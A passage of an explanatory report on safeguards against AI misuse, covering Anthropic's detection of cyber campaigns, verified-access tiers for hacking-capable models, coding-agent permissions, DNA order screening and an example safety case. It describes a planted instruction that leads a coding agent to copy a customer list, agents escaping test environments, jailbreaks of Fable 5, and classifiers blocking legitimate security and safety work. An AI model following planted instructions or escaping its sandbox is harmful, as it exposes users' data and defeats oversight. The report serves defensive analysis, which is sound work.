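Three weeks is 168 times as long as the three-hour cloud takeover. These figures come from different cases, and the fastest intrusion doesn't show how long an average one takes. Anthropic also doesn't explain what ended the use of the key, so three weeks is not strictly a detection time. Even so, the gap is so wide that a much faster investigation would make little difference to the first victim. If Anthropic had detected the 2025 campaign in two days, detection would still have taken 16 times as long as the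 takeover.

Investigators who start from a flag on an account will therefore usually be too late to prevent harm to at least one target, but they can reduce the number of later victims. If an attacker moves on to a new company every few days, cutting detection time from three weeks to one could spare several companies. Protecting the first victim requires intervention within those three hours, either by a block on the agent's actions or by the victim's own defences.

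### What a ban achieves

In most of these cases, closing the accounts took away the labour that had let a few people attack many organisations at once. A determined group can get a replacement account without much difficulty, as Anthropic found when the operator of the virologists' platform returned within days. But attackers running an orchestrated attack depend on a model more than those who want occasional advice, so losing access should disrupt them more.

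Investigations can also improve the safeguards that detect or block later attacks. After the 2025 campaign, Anthropic extended its cyber classifiers and began building early detection for autonomous attacks. It used the study of the 832 accounts to train its classifiers and probes on behaviour the riskiest attackers shared. Its most capable models now have safeguards that immediately block some of that behaviour, such as developing ransomware or copying large amounts of data out of a network.

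As in the phishing example, even a late warning helps the victims limit the damage. It also lets other AI developers look for the same group among their own customers. But the spies have already read the drone makers' emails, and the identity records of 300,000 people will stay useful to thieves for years.

Stolen API keys cause a different problem for account monitoring, which assumes that the account belongs to the person using it. With a stolen key, the provider's records point to an innocent company, and the attacker's requests are mixed with that company's ordinary ones. Anthropic says thieves can sell a key, use it for computing that someone else pays for, or hide behind its owner's identity. A lone hacktivist who attacked European political parties ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys.

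A provider can still notice that a key belonging to a shop's customer service chatbot is being used to scan networks, and cancel it. But cancelling the key does not reveal who was using it, and the thief may have others. Suspending the whole account would cut off a business that is itself a victim. Anthropic says the attackers took these keys from its customers' systems and did not break into its own, so preventing such thefts depends largely on how well thousands of customers protect their keys.

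### The attacks nobody reported

Every case here is one that Anthropic caught. The share of attacks that its monitoring catches is

$$\text{catch rate}=\frac{\text{attacks caught}}{\text{attacks caught}+\text{attacks missed}}$$

and nobody outside the company can calculate it. The number missed is unknown, and Martin points out that the September report doesn't give overall figures even for the misuse that Anthropic detected. A rise in published cases could mean that there are more attacks, that detection has improved or that the company is reporting more of what it finds.

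Independent investigations could provide a rough estimate of Anthropic's catch rate. If security companies listed the campaigns they had traced to Claude without Anthropic's help, the estimate would be the share that Anthropic had already found. It would probably be too high, because careless attackers are easier for everyone to find. Microsoft's report on the hotel networks covers one campaign that Anthropic also found, but one case is far too few to estimate a rate.

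Anthropic also sees only how its own models are used. The law firm Mishcon de Reya makes this point in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), and adds that the most capable attackers may choose open-weight models or other providers to avoid monitoring. If so, the 832 accounts overrepresent attackers who did not expect Anthropic to catch them or thought Claude was worth the risk.

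## Verified access and tool permissions for models with strong hacking skills

The spies and thieves described in Anthropic's September report used the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic had already put extra restrictions on its models with the strongest hacking skills. Verified access can withhold knowledge, planning and execution uplift from unverified users, while tool permissions mainly limit execution.

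AI companies set thresholds for when a model's hacking ability calls for extra safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum compared its members' policies and found two common thresholds. The first is reached when a model can significantly help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, which is mostly knowledge and planning uplift. The second is reached when a model can complete an entire attack without human intervention, which is execution uplift. The policies generally have no threshold for help to highly skilled attackers, although the Forum notes that such attackers may be able to do the most harm.

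### One model under two names

In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release widely, so it offered the model only through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that secure critical software. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the programme began with about 50 partners, and in June Anthropic said it was adding about 150 more.

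On 9 June Anthropic publicly released a model of the same class, Fable 5. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, the same model with the cyber safeguards lifted. When Fable's classifiers detected a request related to cybersecurity, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user got a notice. The classifiers covered every stage of an attack, including surveying a target, writing exploits and moving through its network. Fable's classifiers for all restricted subjects combined triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

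Anthropic also blocked some work on the weaker model. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, a help page from July 2026, divides blocked work on Opus and Sonnet into two categories. The first covers ransomware and mass data theft, which have almost no legitimate use, so users could not apply to unlock them through the verification programme. Verified users could unlock the second category, dual-use work such as exploiting a flaw to confirm that it is real.

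In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive hacking tasks when the classifiers blocked requests outright, though nobody in those tests tried to evade the classifiers. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one, while AISI made progress towards one in a brief trial. Soon after the launch, Anthropic suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a jailbreak technique had prompted US export controls, and that the models had returned by 1 July with a classifier said to block it in over 99% of cases. This does not contradict the earlier tests, since a technique can be serious without being universal, but it suggests that they missed something important.

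Anthropic later loosened the restrictions slightly, designing Fable 5.1's safeguards to block the same risky exchanges but let users search source code for vulnerabilities. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) still described the company's public models as having safeguards that "block most cyber work".

### What applicants have to show

That month Anthropic divided its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers, all of which include Mythos. *Cyber Verification Program*, the guide for applicants, sets out the conditions. Two of the tiers include penetration testing, which means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses.

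| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to intrusions, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Identity or business registration, account security |
| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Also evidence of professional testing, staff background checks and controlled devices |
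| Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | Also an in-depth review with the US government |

Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. In-house red teams have to name their leader and show certificates, published work or a redacted test report. No tier permits extortion, mass destruction of data or any request with a stated malicious intent.

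Permission to test a system is easier to check than a person's purpose. A penetration tester either has the system owner's permission or does not, while it may be impossible to tell whether a virologist wants to make a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance. However, applicants provide this confirmation themselves, so a dishonest applicant could lie.

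OpenAI has been more willing than Anthropic to give large numbers of defenders access. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's approach in April with Anthropic's small Glasswing group. OpenAI's programme is now called Daybreak, and in August the company's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* defined its two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, and Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security research and testing.

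OpenAI published an example in which the default GPT-5.5 and the version for verified users received the same request to write an exploit for a known flaw. The default version declined and offered tools for detecting the flaw, while the version for verified users wrote a demonstration exploit.

By November 2026, a user's tier also determined which models would relax their refusals. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Sol and Luna refuse less for Blue users, but the Astra model keeps its standard safeguards unless the user has Red access. GPT-6 Cyber requires Red access and a further approval.

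### Watching approved users

Approved users face fewer blocks but are still supervised. OpenAI may stop, slow or reroute a verified user's request. Anthropic requires participants to let it store their data, and by default people at Anthropic can review conversations that its automated systems flag. However, an organisation exempt from data retention for Fable or Mythos can use the programme for internal work without Anthropic storing anything. This protects confidential security findings but leaves Anthropic with less evidence if one of the organisation's approved employees misuses the model.

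Both companies also try to stop customers from passing their access on to others, which is what the reseller did in the smallpox-relatives case. OpenAI's June 2026 rules prohibited this altogether. Anthropic may approve a security firm to use Claude on its clients' behalf, but the clients may not prompt the model themselves and may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed.

Some rules protect against stolen accounts. Individual Daybreak users must register at least one physical security key, although they can also sign in with another approved method. OpenAI accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved internet addresses. Anthropic's Defense Access requires API keys to expire within seven days and will stop allowing them on 15 December 2026. Anthropic recommends having software prove its identity to obtain temporary credentials.

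The checks can fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and told their owners to apply again. It did not explain the fault in its notice.

### Four limits on a coding agent

Tool permissions apply after a model has decided what to do. Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to repair the checkout page. The agent can read files, run programs, download shared code and publish the repaired page. One downloaded file contains a planted instruction to copy the shop's customer list to an outside address, and the agent follows it. On another day, without any attack, the agent mistakenly tries to delete the order records.

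Four kinds of limit could prevent some of this damage:

| Limit | How the shop applies it | What it would stop | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated environment | The agent works on a copy of the website, on a separate virtual machine with no real customer data | Reading the customer list, deleting the real orders | A harmful change that the developer later publishes with the repair |
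| Lists of permitted sites and programs | The agent can contact only the shop's code store and one library of shared code, and run only the tools it needs for testing | Sending data to an unknown address, running a network scanner | Misuse of a permitted site or program |
| Short-lived credentials | The agent's password opens only the test system and expires after an hour | A thief using the password the next day | Anything done within the hour |
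| Human confirmation | The developer has to approve publishing, payments and permanent deletion | Deleting the orders or publishing a bad repair, if the developer notices | An action the developer approves without reading it |

Confirmation works best when the agent rarely asks for it. A developer who has to approve every file the agent opens will soon stop reading the requests. Requests are easier to take seriously when the agent needs approval only for irreversible actions.

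Keys that expire quickly limit the damage from theft but don't prevent theft. A seven-day expiry would have interrupted the attackers who used one stolen key for about three weeks, unless they could also steal its replacement. If theft is equally likely at any point in a key's life, a seven-day key has an average of three and a half days left when it is stolen.

Isolation depends on the software and settings that enforce it, and a model with strong hacking skills is better able to find weaknesses in them. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and broken into other systems. Anyone running such an agent therefore has reason to combine isolation with limits outside the environment, such as a separate block on network access.

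### Who sets the limits

The shop's permissions protect it against planted instructions and mistakes. The owner wants the repair to go well, and so wants these limits to work. They can also restrain a dishonest employee who cannot change the settings.

An attacker who runs the agent has no reason to set such limits. They can put the agent on a machine with open internet access, install hacking tools, supply stolen passwords and approve every action. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the attackers themselves gave the human confirmation.

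In the brewing example, a customer can lock the wine cellar and give the worker a kitchen key that works for one afternoon. These limits protect the customer from a careless worker, but they don't stop a customer who wants the worker to break into the neighbour's house.

Only limits that the provider enforces can restrict this attacker. Whatever permissions the attacker has chosen, the provider can refuse a request, pass it to a weaker model, reject an expired credential or close the account. If the provider also runs the agent's tools on its own servers, it can restrict those too. If the tools run on the attacker's machine, the provider controls only the model. If the attacker has downloaded an open-weight model, the provider can't enforce any of these limits.

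The conditions for verified access combine limits that the provider enforces with promises from the customer. If an organisation with Red Team Access exceeds its user limit, Anthropic's system cuts off access until the number falls. The organisation itself attests that it checks its employees' backgrounds and controls which outside addresses its machines can contact. Keeping these promises makes an honest company harder to hijack, but they do little to restrain a company that lied to get access. OpenAI enforces its list of approved addresses, but the list restricts where requests come from, so an agent at an approved address could still attack someone else.

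### No known cyberattacks with Fable or Mythos

Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos in the cases it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Effective safeguards are one of several possible explanations.

The public had little time to misuse Fable, which was available for at most 12 of the roughly 39 weeks, less the suspension. Anthropic offered Mythos only to organisations it had selected, few of which were likely to be criminals. Attackers may also have had little reason to switch from the older models, since they could already do a great deal with them, as the theft of the drone makers' secrets shows. Anthropic can also report only the misuse it detects.

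Even with perfect detection, finding no cases in a small sample of attacks might be only weak evidence that the safeguards work, because it could easily happen by luck. As an invented example, suppose the safeguards had no effect, each attack had a 5% chance of involving Fable or Mythos, and Anthropic examined 20 unrelated attacks. The chance that none involved either model would be $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%.

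Anthropic did find one case of illicit distillation that involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. Better evidence about hacking would be data on how many of the accounts Anthropic banned had tried Fable, how often the classifiers intervened and how much useful help the attackers still got. Anthropic's tests, in which the classifiers stopped all progress on offensive tasks, are more direct evidence that the blocks work against someone who doesn't try to avoid them.

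### The cost to defenders and researchers

Safeguards that block most security work also block the people who protect computer systems. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes being stopped by Claude Code mid-task and getting approval for dual-use work a few days after applying. Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense Access within two days. That is reasonable for planned work but too slow for a company that applies only after discovering an intrusion, since in one of the ShinyHunters attacks, the attackers took control of the victim's cloud in about three hours.

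Small firms have a harder time qualifying. A testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar credential can still apply for Red Team Access, but it must have been registered for at least a year, have at least two testers with security certificates, and provide recent evidence of client work. A lone consultant would not meet these conditions, and individuals can apply only for Defense Access, which does not cover developing exploits. High demand has delayed Anthropic's Red Team decisions beyond its two-week target. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, so some qualified defenders cannot get it.

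Anthropic's restrictions on AI development, which it added alongside those on hacking, have affected safety researchers. Kyle O'Brien, who led the *Deep Ignorance* study, reports that Fable's safeguards flag some of the technical work needed to run large training experiments efficiently, though he does not yet know how much the switch to Opus matters. Anthropic initially planned to weaken Fable's help with frontier AI development in a narrow set of cases without telling the user. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that, after strong protests, Anthropic reversed this within 48 hours and made the switch to Opus visible. Researchers can work around a switch they can see, but they might not notice if hidden interference spoiled an experiment.

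Mowshowitz defends the broad restrictions by arguing that Anthropic would otherwise have withheld Fable from the public, leaving everyone to use Opus all the time. This is a good argument for most users, who rarely trigger the classifiers, but a weaker one for unverified security workers, who get Opus for much of the work they most wanted Fable to do.

Anthropic acknowledges the false positives and says it is working to reduce them. OpenAI says it is working to give Blue users a less restricted Astra. Anthropic has also begun offering help that recipients can get without qualifying for Mythos. *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* (2026) announces free, regular security scans for open-source projects, whose volunteers maintain code that much other software relies on. A separate programme provides engineers and models to operators of critical infrastructure. The company concedes that Glasswing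 has not yet reduced cyber risk enough, although its partners found many vulnerabilities.

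## Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA can check who receives it, much as AI companies check who uses their models. Synthetic DNA is DNA that a machine builds from a written sequence. A customer uploads the sequence, written in the letters A, C, G and T for DNA's four building blocks (nucleotides), and the company posts back the molecule. Laboratories have ordered DNA this way for decades. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) explains that the pieces have become long enough to join into whole genes, or even the genomes of bacteria and viruses.

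Carrying out a biological attack plan requires materials. If the plan calls for synthetic DNA, the attacker usually has to give a supplier the exact sequence, a name, a payment and a delivery address, which is more than most chatbot conversations reveal. Monrad and colleagues (2026) call synthetic DNA an outstanding chokepoint, for this reason among others, in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, an article from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio. RAND includes disrupting access to materials among nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks, according to *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026). An attacker who obtains the DNA still needs laboratory skill to use it.

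### Checking the sequence and the customer

Edward You represented the FBI in the work that led to the first US guidance for DNA suppliers, in 2010. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026), he recalls that the group had to work out what people were ordering and with what intent. Suppliers still address these two questions by checking the sequence and the customer.

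Software first compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens, toxins and other "sequences of concern", and flags any match above a set threshold. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that the comparison covers both the DNA and the protein it encodes. The protein comparison matters because different stretches of DNA can encode the same protein.

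*Beyond sequence similarity* describes screening as a limited rule-out test. Clearing an order means only that the sequence doesn't closely resemble anything on the screening list, not that anyone has shown it to be safe. The test also flags some harmless sequences, because the lists are mostly based on the organism a sequence comes from, and dangerous organisms have many harmless genes.

For the second check, suppliers collect the customer's name, institution, address and contact details. In a guide to the 2024 US rules, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) told suppliers to do this for every order, and to verify that the customer was legitimate when an order contained a sequence of concern.

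A match starts a review. The company should still ship many of the orders it reviews, since vaccine developers need pieces of the viruses they work on. The reviewer considers whether the institution is real, the customer works there and the stated research makes sense. If doubts remain, the company can refuse the order and report it.

One paper says the group behind the 2010 guidance knew more about sequences than about human behaviour, and did much less to address intent. A customer check can expose an invented laboratory, but when a government is behind the work, it has the same weakness as an AI company's identity checks.

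### AI-redesigned proteins

AI tools for protein design can weaken screening by resemblance, because they can write a new sequence for a protein that may fold into much the same shape as the original and perhaps do the same thing. In 2025, a Microsoft-led study in *Science* tested whether screening software recognised redesigned versions of proteins of concern, such as toxins and viral proteins. The software compares sequences, so it could miss versions that differed enough from the originals. The software's makers then updated their tools, which reduced the vulnerability.

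The team used computer predictions to judge which redesigned proteins would probably still work. A later laboratory study of harmless stand-in proteins suggested that the design tools may not be good enough to produce a working protein different enough to get past the updated software.

In July 2026 the Microsoft group and its partners reported a harder test in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026). They examined whether four updated tools could still recognise the redesigned proteins from short fragments of their DNA. They cut 5,505 sequences, including the natural originals, into about 700,000 fragments of 25 to 200 nucleotides. To test for false positives, they also cut 1,036 harmless sequences into about 170,000 fragments. Each order contained all the fragments of one sequence at one length, and the researchers counted the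 sequence as detected if the tool flagged at least one of them.

Two of the four tools did about as well on fragments as on full-length sequences, down to roughly 50 nucleotides. The third missed more of the dangerous sequences as the fragments got shorter, and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones at every length. Alternative versions of the last two tools did better.

The study summarises each tool's performance with Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines both kinds of mistake:

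$$\text{MCC}=\frac{tp\times tn-fp\times fn}{\sqrt{(tp+fp)(tp+fn)(tn+fp)(tn+fn)}}$$

Here $tp$ and $tn$ are the numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences that the tool labelled correctly, $fp$ is the number of harmless sequences it flagged and $fn$ is the number of dangerous ones it missed. A perfect tool scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about 0. With 50-nucleotide fragments, the four tools scored between about 0.5 and 0.8. If a tool were equally accurate on dangerous and harmless sequences, then given the number of each in this test, a score of 0.5 would mean it labelled about 81% of each correctly, and 0.8 would mean about 94%.

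The results are encouraging, with some reservations. Wittmann and colleagues picked redesigned proteins that at least three of the four tools had already flagged at full length, so the test measures how much detection drops when the DNA comes in pieces. It doesn't measure how many redesigned proteins escape detection overall, although the team reports that flagging rates in its sample were similar to those for probably functional designs in general. Several of the researchers work for companies that make or use screening software. The team has withheld the detailed data as hazardous, so anyone who wants to check the results has to request access.

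All four tools flagged fewer fragments as resemblance to the natural protein declined. Wittmann and colleagues think current design tools largely can't produce working proteins different enough to defeat the updated software, but they expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve. A replacement would have to predict what a sequence does rather than check what it resembles. Nobody has such a system ready for use yet, and a fragment of 50 nucleotides, which encodes only about 16 of a protein's building blocks, may contain too little information to make that prediction.

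### The law in December 2026

In the United States, screening has been voluntary for most of its history. The government published guidance in 2010, the industry turned it into standards and the government revised it in 2023, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). A 2024 framework then required researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy only from suppliers that screen, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the US health department's office for emergency preparedness. An executive order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace that framework, which left its future uncertain for 18 months.

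The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, came on 5 November 2026. It will require anyone who receives federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from approved suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. These duties phase in over 340 days, so the policy won't take full effect until October 2027.

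CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that NIST will write the screening standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and test suppliers with simulated attacks, while the health department, working with the agriculture department, will publish the list of approved suppliers. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* adds that one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers mostly vouched for themselves, so outside testing is probably the biggest improvement. But NIST's duties depend on available funding, and Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that it was uncertain whether the money would come.

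The policy doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that also sells to customers the policy does cover may find it simpler to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening. A later administration could also rewrite the policy without Congress's approval.

Two bills before Congress could strengthen screening. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the first, U.S. Congress' *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), in January. It would require the Secretary of Commerce to issue regulations on the security of DNA synthesis. The House bill, H.R. 10197, dates from 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. NTI wants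 the sponsors to merge them into a law covering every supplier, reseller and maker of synthesis machines, and to pass it early in the next Congress.

Support for a law requiring screening is unusually broad. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that in June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening. The manufacturers have a commercial reason to sign, because those that screen compete with others that avoid the expense.

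In voluntary screening guidance published in October 2024, the United Kingdom's science and technology department asks suppliers to check both orders and customers.

The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in late 2025, and the text that the Council of the EU has published describes national rules on screening as "divergent or absent". According to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*, the act would introduce common duties to screen and report orders for certain high-risk products, and would cover desktop synthesis machines. Parliament and the Council must both approve it, according to the European Parliament's *European Biotech Act*. Arthur Cox's *Bridging the gap* reported in mid-2026 that full negotiations between the institutions had not begun, so binding EU-wide rules probably won't take effect soon.

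Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers who want American customers may adopt US screening standards even without a treaty.

### Orders that screening misses

Companies with a screening policy can still ship suspicious orders. In one test, investigators posing as a fictitious organisation ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus's genome. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* reports that 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members commit to screening. Checking the customer should have been easier than checking the sequences, because the organisation had no laboratory.

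Monrad and colleagues want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. They also want public information to leave some doubt about which suppliers have weak screening. If 80% of companies screened perfectly, an attacker who picked one at random would be screened four times out of five, but an attacker who knew which companies were in the other 20% could avoid screening every time.

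Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worries about customers who spread orders over several suppliers, so that each company sees only part of what they are collecting. A company may still flag its part, but its reviewer has less information, as an AI provider does when an attacker divides a task among many accounts. The 2026 fragment study doesn't address this problem, because the tools in it received every piece together. The new US policy could help, since verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, which could connect reports from different companies, though not orders that nobody flagged.

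A desktop synthesiser lets a laboratory make DNA without ordering it. Under the new policy, the machine must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that this applies to newly sold machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or offer trade-ins for the many older machines already in laboratories, but doesn't require it. Screening on desktop machines looks technically manageable, as *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes free, automated software that works on them and keeps customers' sequences private.

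Screening for unfamiliar functions is harder than screening for unfamiliar versions of known proteins. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* argues that someone could in theory design harmful DNA that isn't based on any known pathogen, so it would match nothing on a list of pathogens. How soon anyone could do this is unclear. Even among redesigned versions of known proteins, laboratories have confirmed that only some work.

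Screening also has no effect on an attacker who doesn't need synthetic DNA. Gronvall notes that biologists have many ways to alter DNA without building it from scratch. In the bird flu case that Anthropic described, the research group probably already had samples of the virus. Gronvall considers screening necessary, but because of these limits also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in any outbreak, natural or deliberate.

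### The same check for every AI model

A DNA supplier can check the sequence and the customer, and both checks work the same way wherever the customer got the idea. The order might follow a conversation with Claude, a conversation with a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro with its refusals removed, or a month in a library. In the brewing example, a malt merchant who asks for licences asks every customer, whether the recipe came from a book, an adviser or a hired worker.

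Screening DNA orders matters most for open-weight models, because their developers lose most other ways to intervene once someone has downloaded a copy. A government can tighten suppliers' screening, and the change will affect even people who downloaded their model years earlier.

Screening was paired with execution uplift because it blocks an action, and it would block an AI agent's order as readily as a person's. It also limits what an attacker can do with knowledge and planning help if the plan depends on buying a listed sequence. It does not change the model's ability to explain, advise or write code.

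Screening does not depend on the safeguards of the attacker's AI, but its effectiveness depends partly on what AI can do, which is the problem the Microsoft studies examine. A chatbot could also help an attacker sound like a scientist when a supplier asks about the research, so suppliers have reason to confirm a customer's identity through independent records and not rely on a plausible explanation alone.

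### What victims of cyberattacks can check

Cybersecurity has no close equivalent to the DNA supplier. Attackers mostly need code and information, which they can get from a model or steal. They do rent servers, and the rental companies could check their customers, but in several of Anthropic's cases the attackers used keys stolen from somebody else.

However, an attacker needs a way into the victim's system, usually an unrepaired flaw or a credential, such as a password or key, that the system accepts. Victims can partly control both by installing patches, which are repaired versions of software, and by making stolen credentials harder to use. Neither defence depends on the attacker's AI model. A patch that closes a flaw stops an exploit for it whether Mythos, Kimi or a person wrote the code.

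| | DNA screening | Patching | Credential checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | DNA suppliers and makers of synthesis machines | The software's maker, then every organisation that uses it | Every organisation, for each account |
| What the attacker is denied | A listed DNA sequence | One known flaw | Use of a stolen password or key |
| What it misses | Unlisted functions, attacks without synthetic DNA | Flaws the defenders don't know about, machines nobody has updated | Software flaws, theft of a session that is already logged in |
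| Who suffers if one organisation fails | Possibly anyone | Mainly that organisation and its customers | Mainly that organisation and its customers |

Each time a new software flaw is found, defenders need to patch it before attackers exploit it, and AI can speed up both. A large company with security staff may install a patch within hours, while a small one may not hear of it for months. Kimi K3 could already attack small, weakly defended businesses on its own, so the organisations that most need to patch quickly often have the most trouble doing so.

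Credential checks need less constant work. Requiring a physical security key at login makes a stolen password almost useless by itself, whatever software the organisation runs. The three-hour cloud takeover by ShinyHunters affiliates began with one stolen credential. A check at the first login would have acted before any investigator could, if it covered that type of credential. Login tokens are harder to protect, because a token is the system's record that a user has already passed the check. Short-lived tokens help, as short-lived keys do, but honest users then have to log in more often.

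The last row of the table shows the main difference from biology. An organisation that installs a patch is safe from that flaw even if others don't install it. But if nine DNA suppliers in ten screen their orders, an attacker who finds the tenth can endanger people who have never dealt with any of them. Governments therefore have a stronger case for making every supplier screen than for making every business patch. Among businesses, the case for compulsion is stronger for those whose failures spread to others, such as a software maker with access to its customers' data.

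## Adding the layers together: the UK AI Security Institute's example safety case

An attacker may have to get past a model's trained refusals, a classifier, an account reviewer and a DNA supplier, none of which catches every attempt. Before releasing a model, its developer needs to know how much risk remains with all the safeguards in place. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe one way to estimate this in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. The team came from AISI, the nonprofit Redwood Research, MIT and the research training programme MATS.

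A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the Institute's example, the claim is that an AI assistant does not raise the expected harm from misuse above a threshold the developer has set, such as a number of deaths per year. The developer is hypothetical, so the paper shows a method and does not assess any real model.

AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that such a method is needed because test results for safeguards are hard to turn into decisions about releasing a model. For example, testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours on Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers, but that figure doesn't show how many real attackers would give up.

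### Counting the time that safeguards cost

Clymer and colleagues measure safeguards by how much they slow an attacker down. Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent one route to large-scale harm. A red team then tries to get the assistant to fulfil them, in any order and any wording. Each answer gets a grade from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as an unrestricted version would give. The developer records how many requests each tester gets fulfilled over time.

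The imagined assistant has refusal training, input and output classifiers, identity checks, account bans and a bounty for reported jailbreaks. The developer also retrains the assistant and classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks.

Bans would keep interrupting the testers and make the results erratic, so the developer measures the effect of bans separately. Testers keep their accounts, but the developer adds time to their totals whenever the system would have banned them. A second red team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks again, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that testers can't try.

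The safety case covers novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The testers should be better at evading safeguards than a novice, have at least the same resources and earn money when they succeed. They should not own shares in the developer, because a successful attack could delay a launch. These conditions make it likely that a novice working alone would need more time than the testers did. After release, though, a novice may be able to copy a jailbreak someone else has shared, so testing has to continue and include a search for such jailbreaks.

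### From lost time to remaining risk

The uplift model turns the time measurements into an estimate of yearly harm:

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

Here $a$ is the number of attempts per year and $D$ is the average damage from a successful one. The function $p(t)$ is the chance of success for an attacker who has spent time $t$, and $f_T(t)$ describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying. The integral averages the chance of success over patient and impatient attackers.

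The developer calculates $R$ once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the safeguarded assistant. The uplift is the difference:

$$U = R_{\text{post}} - R_{\text{none}}$$

Safeguards affect the result by slowing attackers down:

$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

In this equation, $r$ is the number of requests the attacker has had answered, $Q$ is the number a novice would make per day with an unrestricted assistant, and $E(r)$ is the time spent evading safeguards to get those answers. An attacker who keeps going eventually reaches the same chance of success as with an unrestricted assistant ($p_{\text{pre}}$), but this takes longer, and many attackers will have given up by then.

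In an invented example, there are ten attempts a year. Eight attackers give up after 60 days and two after 180. Safeguards double the time everything takes, so attackers achieve in 60 days what would have taken them 30 with an unrestricted assistant.

| | Chance of success, 60-day attackers | Chance of success, 180-day attackers | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 1% | 0.028 |
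| Assistant without safeguards | 0.8% | 4% | 0.144 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.2% | 1.5% | 0.046 |

Safeguards reduce the number of successful attacks the assistant adds each year from 0.116 to 0.018, or by 84%. This percentage does not depend on the number of attempts or the damage from each, since both multiply every row equally. But both heavily affect whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If there are 100 attempts a year instead of ten, the assistant with safeguards adds one successful attack about every six years instead of one every 56.

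Safeguards outside the assistant affect other parts of the formula. Clymer and colleagues note that measures such as hardening critical infrastructure reduce either the chance that an attempt succeeds or the damage if it does. In the example, if DNA screening halved every chance of success in the table, it would halve both the uplift and the risk that existed before the assistant's release.

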